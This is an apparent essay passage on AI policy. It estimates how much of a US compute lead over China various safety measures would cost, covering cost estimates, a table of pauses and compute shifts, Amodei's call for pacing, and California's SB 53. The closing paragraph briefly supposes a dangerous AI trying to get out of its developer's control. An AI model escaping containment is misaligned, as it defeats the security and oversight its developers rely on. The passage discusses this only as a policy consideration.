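A lead that is not decisive can still be valuable, because the leader can give up some of it to be more careful. Alexander has estimated the cost of that care. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, together spend about $20 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large developer to do similar work, about a tenth of 1 per cent of the $25 billion or more needed to train a future model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the share to about 1 per cent, and he added another 1 per cent for outside audits and devices that report where chips are.

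On this estimate, safety rules would reduce a ten-to-one lead to about 9.8 to one. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that would shorten the lead by less than three days. A three-to-one lead would shorten by the same number of days.

More ambitious measures would use up much more of a lead. Alexander considers the possibility that his estimate is off by a factor of ten and that ten such rules add up. Aschenbrenner suggests that a leader might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large fraction of its compute to research on keeping AI under control. The table shows what would remain of each lead if the follower kept going at full speed.

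| Measure | Cost in months | Left at three to one | Left at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2% to costs | 0.1 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Half of all compute moved to safety research | 3.1 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Ten rules that each add 10% | 4.2 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| A six-month pause | 6.0 | None; about one month behind | 4.2 |

A country with ten times its rival's compute could take any one of these measures and stay ahead. With three times as much, it would keep a comfortable lead after the first and a narrow one after the second, but it would fall behind if it paused for six months.

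In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators probably reduce a company's lead only slightly. Coordination among American companies would keep their ranking the same but let China catch up, unless the American lead was large or China slowed down too.

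Aschenbrenner objects that a country only two months ahead would have no time to spare and would race as fast as it could, while one two years ahead could pause to get important decisions right. Anthropic similarly warns that close competition would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. A three-to-one lead in compute amounts to a lead much closer to two months than to two years.

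Faster AI research would make this worse. At ten times the present pace, a ten-to-one lead would last about a month, so a safety test that took people a month would use up the whole lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. AI systems might also speed up safety research, but nobody knows by how much.

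The objection also depends on the assumption that the follower will race whatever the leader does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is currently set on reaching superintelligence first. How much the leader loses by slowing down also depends on whether its lead was decisive. If a five-month lead would not let the United States impose its will on China, giving up two of those months to be more careful is a modest loss.

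Some safety rules may even protect the lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure their unreleased models, and Alexander points out that measures to stop a dangerous AI from getting out also make it harder for spies to get in. If a country has three times its rival's compute, the theft of a finished model could erase nearly all of its five-month lead. Rules that slowed the country by three days would therefore make up for that delay if they lowered the chance of such a theft by about two percentage points.
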